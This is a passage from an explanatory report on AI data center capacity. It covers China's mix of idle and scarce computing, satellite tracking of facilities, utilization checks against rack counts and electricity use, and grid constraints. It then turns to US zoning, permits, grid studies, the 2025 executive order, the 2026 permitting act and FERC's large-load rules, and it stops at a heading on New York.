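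Xie's company sells computing, so Xie has a reason to emphasize scarcity. The prediction also requires rental to grow much faster than 62% a year, a rate that would increase it a little more than fourfold in three years. Rental's share of supply has to grow sixfold in that time, so if total supply doubled, rental would have to grow twelvefold, or about 130% a year.

Prices outside China also indicate a shortage. In 2026, *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that H100 rents had risen 40%. It attributed the rise partly to demand for Anthropic's models and partly to growing use of open models, including the Chinese models GLM and Kimi K2.5. Rents for older chips normally fall as faster ones arrive, so a rise for the H100, which dates from 2022, suggests that customers were taking whatever they could get.

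The SemiAnalysis figure isn't specific to China, and export controls partly separate China's market from those elsewhere. If Chinese rents had also risen 40% from 75,000 yuan, an eight-chip H100 server would rent for 105,000 yuan a month, still less than in early 2024. A new index from SMM, a Shanghai company best known for publishing metal prices, may provide better evidence. The index, launched at the November conference, gives reference rents for different GPU models. If it showed H100 rents rising while rents for less popular chips stayed flat, that would support Zheng's account.

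### Mismatches by chip, hour and place

Zheng attributes the simultaneous surplus and shortage to three mismatches, one of which is between the chips a center has and what a customer needs. A company that wants 4,000 linked accelerators for a training run cannot assemble them from eight cities with 500 each, even if all of them are idle. A company that wants only a few accelerators may still turn down an idle center because its software does not run on the chips there.

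The second mismatch is by hour. Demand for inference follows users' working and waking hours, so capacity is short at peak times and idle at night. For example, suppose a service needs 1,000 accelerators for eight hours a day and 250 for the other sixteen. Its average use is

(8 × 1,000 + 16 × 250) ÷ 24 = 500 accelerators,

or 50% of what the operator must own. That operator has no spare chips at the busiest hour, yet half of its capacity is idle on average. Some idleness is therefore unavoidable, and 100% is the wrong standard for judging an inference center.

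Cheaper rates at night would encourage customers to postpone work that isn't urgent, but Zheng says China's computing market has no such pricing. Sun Tianyin, a part-time researcher at Tsinghua University, suggested moving flexible jobs to times and places with spare renewable power, as long as they met their deadlines. That would suit the western provinces, where The Strategist says cuts in renewable output still exceed 30%.

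The third mismatch is location, since many customers are in eastern cities while much of the cheap power is in the west. The Strategist gives solar prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in some eastern regions. But remote areas did not have enough fiber-optic cable to move large amounts of data quickly, so operators had to pay more for transmission.

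Subsidies can make the geographic mismatch worse. Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer more generous computing vouchers than poorer cities such as Kunming, in the southwest, so the vouchers support demand in places that already have most of it.

Some of the idle capacity blamed on distance is due to equipment. Irene and Nick cite a March 2026 article in Communications Weekly, a newspaper under MIIT, which found that some western hubs still had mostly general-purpose servers, which could not do much AI work in any location. The newspaper also reported that many eastern companies were unwilling to move their work west because of network delays. The extra milliseconds hardly matter for chatbots, so these companies may also be worried about reliability, data transfer costs or unfamiliar chips.

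### How the shift to inference stranded some sites

In 2023 and 2024, many local governments built data centers for customers who would train their own large models, but most of them soon gave up training. Of the 144 companies that registered large language models with China's internet regulator in 2024, only about 10% were still investing in large-scale training in 2025, according to the Economic Observer, a Chinese newspaper that Sixth Tone cites. That leaves about 14 companies, and the largest have their own data centers.

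The other companies still need computing, but mostly to use a finished model, adapt it to their own data or run it privately. Huxiu argues that this will make demand steadier, because a company trains a model only occasionally but answers users' requests all day. The shift could leave some local centers without tenants while raising total demand for computing.

Accelerators bought for training can usually run inference too, and centers too small to train leading models are large enough for it. The harder part of switching to inference is changing how the center operates. A training tenant might rent an entire cluster for months and bring its own engineers. Inference customers are smaller and more numerous, and they expect the service to work at any hour. The operator has to load suitable models, tune them to its chips, balance requests among servers and bill each customer for usage.

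CAICT found that training and inference require quite different technology, services and operations from a center, and that demand for advanced technical services was growing fast. A local investment company that planned to collect rent may not have the staff to provide those services. Zheng would judge centers by how many days pass between signing a contract and running the customer's first job reliably. By that measure, a center full of working accelerators might still be months from being useful.

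Some traditional data center operators are moving from renting racks toward packages that include network capacity and maintenance, and toward pay-as-you-go AI computing. Zheng suggests combining long contracts for steady demand with extra capacity on request. Yuan Zhonghua, who heads an alumni association at a Shanghai business school, would charge for each request to a model. Per-request pricing would shift more of the risk of idle chips onto the operator, because a customer who rents a whole server pays for it even when it is idle.

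### Waste, or the wrong kind of capacity

The Strategist presents the idle centers as large-scale waste, caused by provinces competing for investment with little regard for customers. Its main example is Guizhou, which has not made a profit on its data centers despite heavy subsidies. Shaanxi, which is not one of the eight hubs, built 22 large data centers in the hope of becoming one. President Xi Jinping complained about the same pattern at a Communist Party meeting, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

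The electricity discounts of up to 50% that The Strategist also cites are weaker evidence of poor demand. They go only to centers with Chinese chips, so they are at least as likely to be part of Beijing's chip policy. Guizhou's losses are stronger evidence, though a province might accept them for jobs and tax revenue.

The Huxiu commentary, a direct response to JPMorganChase's report, argues that "overcapacity" is the wrong word. It objects to the 80% figure mainly because the figure combines AI centers with ordinary hosting, cloud and supercomputing sites. It accepts that many local AI centers have low utilization, but says the country as a whole has too little of the computing that customers can use well. On this view, the remedy is better software, scheduling and service, which building fewer centers would not provide.

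This argument fits 2026 better than 2024. Rents for the H100 fell in 2024, when it was among the most sought-after chips in the country, so the surplus then was not limited to poor hardware or unfamiliar software. By 2026, good capacity was scarce again, and the remaining surplus was mostly in centers that few customers wanted.

The two sides also judge different things. Huxiu's argument is about the national total, but a single center that cannot cover its costs is overcapacity in the ordinary sense, even if Tencent is short of chips elsewhere. Huxiu itself expects some centers to become sunk costs if they find neither customers nor software support. It compares them to China's solar, electric vehicle and battery industries, which overbuilt and then consolidated around the stronger producers.

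Sixth Tone is more hopeful, comparing the idle centers to the American fiber-optic cables of the late 1990s. By some estimates, 85–95% of that fiber was unused after the dot-com crash, but the cheap capacity later helped Google, Facebook and Netflix grow. Idle Chinese centers could similarly give local startups cheap computing, and a new center in Zhengzhou was reportedly giving vouchers to technology companies.

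The comparison works for only part of a data center. A building or a substation can last for decades, as fiber in the ground does, but the servers, which cost more, do not. An owner who waits five years for customers will probably still have a useful building but will need to buy new chips.

Bankruptcy could bring some of these centers back into use sooner. The original owner needs enough rent to recover what it spent, but a buyer who gets the center cheaply needs only enough to cover running costs and a much smaller investment. The original investors would still lose their money, even if the new owner later rented out every server.

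## Building-by-building tracking: what China has built, where and how fast

To judge how much of China's data center capacity is idle, one needs to know the total. Published estimates of that total differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). SemiAnalysis, the research firm where all three work, has tried to produce a better figure by counting buildings one at a time.

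### How trackers find and measure a data center

Researchers who track data centers from outside combine several kinds of evidence, because each kind leaves something out.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it misses in China |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | When crews cleared the land and finished the roof; how much cooling equipment is there | The chips, tenants and workload inside |
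| Permits | The number of generators and planned buildings | Projects whose permits are not online |
| Company filings | Capacity, orders and sometimes customers | Private companies, including ByteDance |
| Leases | Who has reserved a building, and from when | Whether the tenant has installed any chips |

Company filings are a particularly weak source for tracking China's data centers. Only two Chinese data center landlords, GDS and VNET, have shares listed in the United States, and they won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed from 2024 to 2026.

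Epoch AI gets from a satellite image to an estimate of computing power in four steps:

1. Analysts look for cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and a substation close together. Chinese substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings, so the cables coming out of them are the main clue.
2. They count the cooling units and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Computers turn almost all of their electricity into heat, so this also gives the approximate power of the IT equipment.
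3. They compare the result with other evidence, such as the capacity of the generators.
4. They infer the type and number of chips from the power available and from what the owner has probably bought.

Different indicators of power capacity agreed fairly well at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimated 286 megawatts for four buildings from their cooling equipment, compared with a 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when it estimates 100 megawatts, the true value should usually be between about 70 and 140.

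It is harder to tell whether a building is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* judges one building operational partly because an August 2026 image showed colored streaks over some of its cooling fans. Spinning fans produce these streaks because a satellite records each color at a slightly different moment. They indicate that equipment inside is producing heat, but not whether a customer is paying to use it.

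Small sites are the largest gap in this tracking. Epoch AI's database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, and it mostly leaves out sites below 100 megawatts. A Chinese municipal center with 1,000 H100 chips needs little more than 1 megawatt. Satellite trackers are therefore most likely to miss these small centers, which are also the most likely to be idle.

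Satellite images are still a useful check on announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee with the companies' announcements and finds inconsistencies. Sinocities' earlier map, *Mapping China's inland data centers*, relied on news reports and company announcements, and its author, Andrew Stokols, warned that some of the projects had not broken ground.

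Trackers can also disagree widely. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that about 5 gigawatts of the US capacity due in 2026 was under construction. SemiAnalysis, using its own satellite-image model, argued that the true figure was several times higher and that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts. Because estimates differ this much for the United States, where permits are easier to find, a count of Chinese buildings deserves a wide margin of error.

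### What SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis's China model, published in September 2026, covers more than 1,000 facilities belonging to over 60 operators, with a combined capacity of more than 24 gigawatts. The firm puts the United States at 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026, the rest of the Asia-Pacific region at about 15, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa together at about 14. By these figures, China has the world's second-largest data center capacity, a little over two-fifths of the US total.

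About 20 gigawatts of additional Chinese projects have expected delivery dates, and about 30 gigawatts more have only been announced. If all of them were built, China's data center capacity would triple.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of the delivered capacity and rents nearly all of its share. *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives the firm's figures for the end of 2026: 5.3 gigawatts for ByteDance, 3.9 for Alibaba, 2.4 for Tencent, 1.1 for Baidu and 1.0 for Huawei. Together the five have 13.7 gigawatts, or about 57% of the 24-gigawatt total.

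Those figures are hard to reconcile with mostly empty data centers. Everlyn and colleagues nonetheless accept that vacancy is high. They argue that the Chinese industry grew up serving many small customers, while AI companies want large blocks of space, so the country can have empty halls and a shortage of AI capacity at once. A lease is also weaker evidence of use than a running server. Goldman Sachs found in July 2026 that customers were moving into new space more slowly than expected, partly because both Chinese and imported chips were scarce.

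SemiAnalysis sells this data to customers that include large cloud companies, chipmakers and investors, according to its *Datacenter Industry Model*. The September article is partly an advertisement for the full product, and the firm benefits if readers believe that other estimates are poor and that the Chinese market is too important to ignore. It also has a reason to be accurate, since some customers could spot mistakes about their own buildings. But outsiders cannot check the list of facilities, so the total needs testing against other evidence.

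### Checking the total against racks and electricity

The official count of 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025 implies a larger fleet, about 34 gigawatts at 2.5 kilowatts per rack. That is close to the 32 gigawatts that Selvaraju and colleagues estimate for the same date.

SemiAnalysis's figure is about 10 gigawatts lower, even though it is more recent. Small sites could account for the difference. MIIT had licensed at least 7,000 computing centers by mid-2025, while SemiAnalysis tracks just over 1,000 facilities. The other 6,000 or so would need to average only 1.7 megawatts each to close the gap. Most of them are probably ordinary server rooms, which matter little for AI.

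Electricity use gives a rough test of how much of the fleet is running. Dividing a year's consumption by 8,760 hours gives the average draw, and dividing that by the national PUE of 1.42 removes cooling and other overhead. Selvaraju and colleagues and BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, publish 2030 forecasts with growth rates that can be used to calculate 2025 figures. The other two figures come from Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026), which cites CAICT, and from Zhao, Fan and Han's *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* in the Chinese business magazine Caixin.

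| Origin of the figure | Year | Electricity used, billion kWh | Average draw, GW | IT equipment alone, GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selvaraju and colleagues (implied) | 2025 | 121 | 13.8 | 9.7 |
| BloombergNEF (implied) | 2025 | 131 | 15.0 | 10.5 |
| CAICT, cited by Xinhua | 2024 | 166 | 18.9 | 13.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2025 | 196 | 22.4 | 15.8 |

China's data center capacity grew quickly during 2025, so mid-year capacity is the fairer comparison. MIIT counted 10.85 million racks in June 2025, equivalent to about 27 gigawatts. By the three 2025 estimates, IT equipment drew on average between 36% and 58% of that capacity.

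If 80% of this fleet had been switched off and the rest had run at full power all year, data centers would have used about 67 billion kilowatt-hours. Even the lowest estimate of their actual use is nearly twice that. A full data center doesn't draw its maximum power all the time. If it typically averages 70% of that maximum, the middle of Epoch AI's range for large AI sites, then between 51% and 83% of China's racks were in use. The 63% that Liu Liehong gave for the EDWC program in 2024 falls between those two figures.

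The test is stronger evidence that racks are not empty than that machines are not underused, because a server that is on but idle still uses electricity. It also covers data centers of every kind, so a few thousand idle accelerators in a county town would not affect the result. If the forecasters estimated electricity use by assuming how heavily the data centers were loaded, their figures are not independent evidence of that load.

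Averages also hide large differences between sites. Zhao and colleagues report that some centers reach 80% utilization almost immediately, while others stay at 10% to 20% for years. The fleet as a whole is probably more than half occupied, with most of the empty capacity in particular places and among small owners.

### How fast the buildings go up

Chinese developers routinely deliver 100-megawatt data centers in under 12 months, according to SemiAnalysis. Its main example is Galaxy, a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, that its staff visited in September 2026. The wind turbine maker Envision is building the campus for two internet companies. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026) report in *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* that Envision delivered the first 120 megawatts in August 2026, within a year and at a fifth of US costs.

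The saving appears to cover the building and its power and cooling systems. Epoch AI estimates that these and the land cost $12 billion per gigawatt, out of a total of $38 billion. Cutting that $12 billion to a fifth would save $9.6 billion, or about a quarter of the total. A Chinese developer that pays more for its chips could lose much of that advantage.

Labor is one reason for the speed. Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* reports that the development zone around Galaxy had 22 data center projects under way and nearly 30,000 construction workers, an average of more than 1,300 per project. Developers also use prefabricated modules, which SemiAnalysis calls standard practice in China, though Tan and colleagues note that developers rarely build in a fully modular way with so much labor available.

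Envision can also accept a poor return on the building because the campus will buy Envision's wind power and equipment. The company's wind farms for the first two phases have a capacity of 420 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. Turbines in the area average 35% to 40% of their maximum output, so the farms should supply an average of 147 to 168 megawatts, or 61% to 70% of the 240 megawatts those phases need.

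Satellite images of another Ulanqab campus show a more mixed record on construction speed. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that the eastern buildings took roughly a year each, from land clearing to operation. However, its own dates show that the first two took 15 and 19 months. Crews began clearing the land in late March 2024, and the buildings opened in July and November 2025. The western buildings are on course to take about two years each.

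But the developer worked on several buildings at once, and the campus had 221 megawatts running about 20 months after clearing began, an average of more than 130 megawatts a year. SemiAnalysis's figure of 12 months is therefore credible as the pace of a well-run campus, though not every building meets it. The images don't show why the western half was slower. VNET could have been short of money, chips or customers, or in less of a hurry.

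The opening dates are also partly guesswork, because Epoch AI assumes a building starts running three months after its structure is complete. According to Global Times, the first phase of VNET's Ulanqab cluster has been operating since October 2024, but an image from February 2025 shows five buildings without finished roofs. The October date may refer to another VNET site nearby.

Envision plans to finish all 800 megawatts by the end of 2027. It would have to add 680 megawatts in 16 months, about four times the pace of the first phase.

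### When the grid takes longer than the building

SemiAnalysis describes Chinese developers as largely free of power constraints, but Zhao and colleagues disagree, at least about particular places. They report that a large computing center takes 8 to 24 months to build, while a traditional substation takes three to five years to plan, approve and build. If work on both started on the same day and the center was finished in a year, it would wait two to four years for its full power supply.

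Chinese developers can build quickly only where the grid company has already added capacity, or where they can arrange their own supply, as Envision did. The Star reports that BloombergNEF finds local power is already a bottleneck in some parts of China because grid projects take longer to build than data centers. In Guizhou's Gui'an New Area cluster, the grid company had to build a 500-kilovolt substation to double the area's capacity. Data centers now use nearly 30% of the electricity in Zhangjiakou, the cluster northwest of Beijing.

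Grid companies also have trouble deciding how much capacity to build. A new 100-megawatt center might draw 80 megawatts within months or 10 for several years, and the grid company cannot see inside it to judge which is more likely. If the company builds for 80 megawatts and the tenants never come, the substation will be underused along with the data center. If it waits for the tenants before building, the center may lose them.

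China can err on the side of building. Its two big grid companies plan to invest more than 5 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years, according to Everlyn and colleagues. National electricity use exceeded 10 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, and Gao Xing, an analyst at China Securities, estimates that AI adds only about 1% of that each year. Power shortages are local and temporary, but a developer who picks the wrong place could still wait years for electricity.

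### Has computing moved west?

Irene and Nick argue that EDWC has mostly failed to move computing to the remote west. They cite CAICT's 2025 ranking of provinces and major cities by where the country's chips are:

1. Hebei
2. Guangdong
3. Jiangsu
4. Guizhou
5. Inner Mongolia
6. Shanghai
7. Zhejiang
8. Beijing
9. Shanxi
10. Shandong

Seven of the ten in the ranking are in the east. Irene and Nick see the pattern as exurban, with developers leaving central Beijing or Shanghai for cheaper land in neighboring provinces. The ranking has no quantities, so it doesn't show what share of the total the seven hold.

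BloombergNEF reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in September 2026, finding that more than half of China's data center pipeline is in the north and northwest, including Inner Mongolia. It expects that region to become the country's largest source of computing capacity by 2028 and to hold a third of live capacity by 2030.

CAICT ranked what already existed, while BloombergNEF counted what developers plan to build. A rough calculation shows that the two are compatible. It uses national totals from Selvaraju and colleagues, who expect 28 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030. In this calculation, the north and northwest get half of the additions and a third of the final total.

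| | End of 2025 | Added by 2030 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North and northwest | 6 GW | 14 GW | 20 GW |
| Rest of China | 26 GW | 14 GW | 40 GW |
| Region's share | 19% | 50% | 33% |

On these figures, the north and northwest have less than a fifth of China's current capacity, which fits BloombergNEF's description of the region's operating fleet as much smaller. Even in 2030, two-thirds of China's capacity would be elsewhere, but the region can still rank first because that share is divided among several others.

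The forecast depends on developers carrying out their plans. Inner Mongolia has 25 gigawatts of announced projects, according to Tan and colleagues. Ulanqab alone has contracts for more than 5 million standard racks, or 12.5 gigawatts at 2.5 kilowatts each. But the city's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 490 megawatts, or 4% of the contracted amount.

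Inner Mongolia's computing power nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, so a ranking from 2025 is already out of date. The two Inner Mongolian campuses that Epoch AI tracks, at Horinger and Ulanqab, hold the equivalent of about 204,000 H100s, or roughly 200,000 petaflops at 16-bit precision, which makes the regional total plausible.

Zhongwei, in Ningxia, has reached 283,100 petaflops, according to Xinhua. In 2024, Stokols called it one of the smaller and slower clusters. If local and national officials count computing capacity the same way, Inner Mongolia and Zhongwei together hold about 30% of the intelligent computing that MIIT reported for June 2026. The west's share of AI computing may therefore be well above its share of racks, since newer sites have more accelerators.

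Much of this "western" capacity is also close to Beijing. Ulanqab is about 350 kilometers away, and a signal takes roughly 4 milliseconds to make the round trip, according to The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape*. Zhangjiakou lies between the two. Datong, in Shanxi, is outside the eight hubs, but its computing industry used more than 6 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, more than Ulanqab's did. Developers are building along an arc west and northwest of the capital. Irene and Nick could describe a campus there as being in a distant exurb of Beijing, while BloombergNEF includes one in Ulanqab in its count for the north and northwest.

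Data centers in distant provinces are harder to use. An executive at a computing company told Caixin that sending training data from east to west over a network could take months, so companies sometimes ship hard drives instead. A hypothetical 10-petabyte dataset would take about three months to send at 10 gigabits per second. Network charges can also cancel out the savings from cheaper power.

Wang Zhaoyang, who runs Alibaba's data centers, says training is expanding westward while new inference sites are opening in the east. The Yangtze River Delta still ranks first for competitiveness in BloombergNEF's analysis, but high power prices and energy quotas limit how much developers can add there. If inference grows faster than training, as many in the industry expect, the east could keep more of the market than today's pipeline implies.

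### What Guizhou has gained

Guizhou, a poor and mountainous southwestern province, is the best place to look for long-term effects on a host region. It began trying to attract data centers in 2013, well before EDWC, and ranks fourth on CAICT's list.

Guizhou's economy doubled over the past decade, growing by an average of 7.4% a year. Its wage growth in that time was the second-lowest in the country, according to DSET, a Taiwanese research institute cited in The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills*. Two DSET researchers infer that data centers bring heavy investment in land and equipment but do little for local incomes. This is plausible because a finished data center employs few people and much of the money goes to equipment suppliers elsewhere.

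Guizhou also has one of the heaviest debt burdens in China. DSET ranked it 30th among the provinces for debt relative to revenue in 2024 and 27th for debt relative to GDP, where a higher number means heavier debt. Data centers are only part of the cause, because the province has also invested heavily in other infrastructure. It would probably have had large debts and low wages even without them. A fairer test would compare Guizhou with a similar province that built roads and bridges but not data centers.

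Residents of Gui'an told reporters in July 2026 that the data centers had brought a better main road, more trade and jobs close to home. China tightly controls dissent, so the absence of complaints means little, but wage statistics for a whole province could miss specific benefits like the road and the jobs. Stokols, now at Singapore Management University, says local governments hope data centers will attract other digital businesses, but that the immediate benefits have been elusive in China and elsewhere.

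## Laws, permits and grid connections: what it takes to build in the United States

In parts of China, a developer can finish a data center years before the grid company finishes the substation that will power it. American developers have the same problem, and no national agency approves their projects as a whole. Any one of the bodies that must approve a project can stop it by refusing.

Much of the wait to build a data center is for a grid study, a power line or a transformer rather than for a permit, which is a government's permission to build or run something. People in the industry tend to call all of the waiting "permitting delays", although issuing permits faster wouldn't get transformers delivered sooner.

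### One 300-megawatt campus, step by step

Suppose a developer plans a 300-megawatt AI campus on farmland, with power from the grid. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the campus would cost about $11.4 billion.

| Step | Who decides | Legal limit or likely wait | Can it run alongside other steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | City council or county board | Up to 12 months in Virginia | Yes, at the developer's risk |
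| Air permit | State environmental agency | Up to 12 months for a major source | Yes |
| Water supply and discharge | Local utility and state agency | About 6 months for a discharge permit | Yes |
| Load study and contract | Utility and grid operator | Roughly 2 years in the mid-Atlantic | Yes, but the contract follows the study |
| Grid upgrades | Utility, with state approval for major lines | About 2.5 to 7 years | Only after the study |
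| Federal review, if any | Agency that controls the land, money or permit | 1 to 2 years, plus time for remaining permits | Yes |

To build on farmland, a developer usually has to ask the local board to rezone it. The board gives public notice, holds hearings and votes. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, the board must decide within 12 months unless the applicant agrees to wait longer. Residents have more influence at this stage than at any later one, because a board has wide discretion to refuse, while a state regulator normally has to approve an application that meets its standards. A refusal can come quickly. The city council in New Brunswick, New Jersey, voted down a small data center less than two weeks after the proposal became public, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026).

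Where zoning already allows data centers, a developer can sometimes avoid a discretionary vote. California ended that option in September 2026 with a law requiring environmental review of every data center, according to Mondaq's *California’s Governor Signs Nation’s “Most Comprehensive” Data Center Laws* (2026). The governor can offer faster handling of lawsuits to projects that meet strict conditions, including having enough zero-carbon storage to run at full load for four hours. A 300-megawatt campus would need 1,200 megawatt-hours.

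State agencies issue most air permits under the federal Clean Air Act. Even a data center campus that takes all its power from the grid needs one for its diesel backup generators. Under the act, the agency has a year after receiving a complete application to decide whether to permit a major source of pollution. Smaller sources can use simpler permits.

The local water utility decides whether it can supply the site, and in some states a new well needs state approval. If the campus releases cooling water into a river, federal rules require the operator to apply for a discharge permit at least 180 days in advance. An operator that uses the city sewer deals with the sewer utility instead.

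The load study models which parts of the grid would overload if the campus drew 300 megawatts. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., has proposed a 12-month study process that it describes as twice as fast as the current one, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). That implies the current process takes about two years, although PJM designed it mainly for power plants. After the study, the developer signs a contract that sets who pays for new equipment and the minimum amount of power the campus must pay for, even if it uses less.

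If the study finds overloads, the utility has to build upgrades, which may include a larger substation or a new transmission line. The state utility commission usually has to approve a new line. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, was warning of waits of up to seven years for the largest sites. The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, offers new customers interruptible service for up to seven years, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

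Most data center campuses built on private land with private money need no federal environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies when a federal agency must make a decision of its own, such as whether to lease land, give money or let a builder fill wetlands. The agency then has one year to complete a shorter assessment or two years to complete a full impact statement. The Army Corps of Engineers has a general permit for fills of up to half an acre, which normally lets work begin if the Corps raises no objection within 45 days.

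### Which wait sets the opening date

Because the permits can run in parallel, the slowest one matters more than their sum. The slow grid steps come one after the other. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer at 128 weeks in 2025, or about 30 months. If every application goes in on the same day, and the utility orders a transformer only after the study, the waits are

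permits without federal review: 12 months

permits with a full federal review: 24 + 3 = 27 months

grid study and transformer: 24 + 30 = 54 months.

The developer could put up the building during the last of these. PJM's 12-month study would bring the opening forward by a year, but halving the permit time would not bring it forward at all.

The zoning vote or the air permit could finish last at a site beside a substation with spare capacity, which might need only a short grid study and no new transformer. A grid connection can also depend on permits, because a power line needs permits of its own and may cross federal land. Permitting reform can therefore help a data center indirectly, by speeding up the line that serves it.

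Speculative applications also cause delays. A developer can ask several utilities for the same 300 megawatts and build wherever a utility answers first, so engineers end up studying campuses that will never be built. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests in the state and prove they control their site, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026).

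### Gas plants on site, and connections that can be cut

The main alternative to a grid connection is to generate power on the campus from natural gas. The developer avoids waiting for a transmission line but needs turbines or engines, a pipeline connection and a larger air permit. The local board may have to approve a power plant as well as a data center.

The type of air permit a developer needs depends on the equipment. Turbines that supply 300 megawatts all year generate about 2.6 million megawatt-hours. If they emit 0.3 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, they produce roughly 390 tons a year, above the 250 tons at which most simple gas turbines count as a major source. Catalytic controls that cut the rate to 0.09 pounds reduce the total to about 120 tons, and the developer may qualify for a simpler permit. Limits are much lower where the air already fails federal standards,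 and other pollutants also count.

Some large projects avoid the grid by using their own power. Kern mentions a Chevron gas plant that will supply a Microsoft data center directly, and argues that the projects actually being built in Texas have their own power and a customer. The gas plant will take some of the burden off the grid, but its neighbors will be exposed to noise and exhaust. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* notes that developers were putting such generators near rural communities.

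A campus with its own plant may still want a grid connection as backup, and grid operators have become stricter about charging for it. PJM wants to let customers subtract at most 50 megawatts of on-site generation from their grid use, so a 300-megawatt campus that generated all its own power could still face charges for 250 megawatts. The reasoning is that the grid would suddenly have to supply the whole campus if the plant broke down. Federal regulators exempted certain factories whose power plant also provides steam, because the factory shuts down when the plant does, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026).

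A developer can also connect sooner by agreeing to use less power when supply is short. Under PJM's proposal, it would have to be able to cut its use within five minutes. A first failure would suspend the service for 120 days, and a second would end it. The developer would need batteries, its own generators or computing jobs it can pause. It could not rely on diesel backup alone, because air permits usually limit how many hours those generators can run.

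### The 2025 executive order and the 2026 permitting act

President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts and the power plants and lines that serve them. It directs agencies to exempt more projects from detailed review under the National Environmental Policy Act, and to presume that federal funding below half of a project's cost does not trigger that review. Agencies must also offer federal land and consider a new general permit for wetlands. In September 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency announced plans to let builders who do not yet have an air permit start on the parts of a site that emit nothing.

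The order acts only through federal agencies, so it cannot rezone land or shorten a utility's grid connection study. A campus on private farmland with no wetlands therefore gains little from it beyond a possible earlier start.

Congress went further with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19, 2026, and the House followed 249–176 on December 1, sending it to Trump, who was expected to sign it, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). The act keeps NEPA's one-year and two-year deadlines, which were already law. The Legal 500's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026) describes what it adds:

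- After the review, participating agencies have 90 days to decide on a project's remaining federal approvals, and other agencies have 120.
- Opponents have 150 days to file many kinds of lawsuit. Until now they have generally had six years to sue under NEPA.
- Only people who raised an issue in detail during the comment period can generally sue over it.
- A court that finds a flawed NEPA review will generally send it back to the agency and leave the approval in force.

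The act will probably affect data centers most through pipelines, transmission lines and power plants, which need federal approval more often than the data centers themselves do. Supporters also point to its requirement that large technology users help pay for grid upgrades.

Opponents say the act weakens environmental review, tribal consultation and the courts' ability to correct agencies. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon worried that it would make data centers easier to build and power, according to CBS News' *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects*. Ron Wyden, Oregon's other senator, sought a vote on banning data centers from public land. The limits on lawsuits would most affect residents who learn of a project late, because they could lose the right to sue before they know what to object to.

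### FERC's attempt to speed up large connections

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission, while states regulate power sales to local customers such as data centers. POWER magazine's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts.

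On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to defend their existing rules or propose new ones, rather than writing a single national rule. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) describes this as less than the Trump administration wanted. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, according to *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026). The orders do not cover most of Texas, whose grid lies largely outside FERC's authority.

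All six operators had filed proposals by early December. Holland & Knight finds that the proposals use similar tools, such as deposits, proof that a project is ready and contracts to recover costs, but set different terms. New England's operator would require a customer that wants uninterrupted service to bring new power supply. The Southwest Power Pool would share upgrade costs across the region only up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. A 300-megawatt campus that needed $100 million of upgrades would reach the $25 million limit and owe the other $75 million.

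None of this will help a campus soon. PJM has asked FERC to rule within 120 days but expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027, so a 12-month study would finish in late 2028 at the earliest. FERC may also reject the proposal. In October it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut off large loads that lacked matching new generation. The commission found that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

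### New York's pause on state permits

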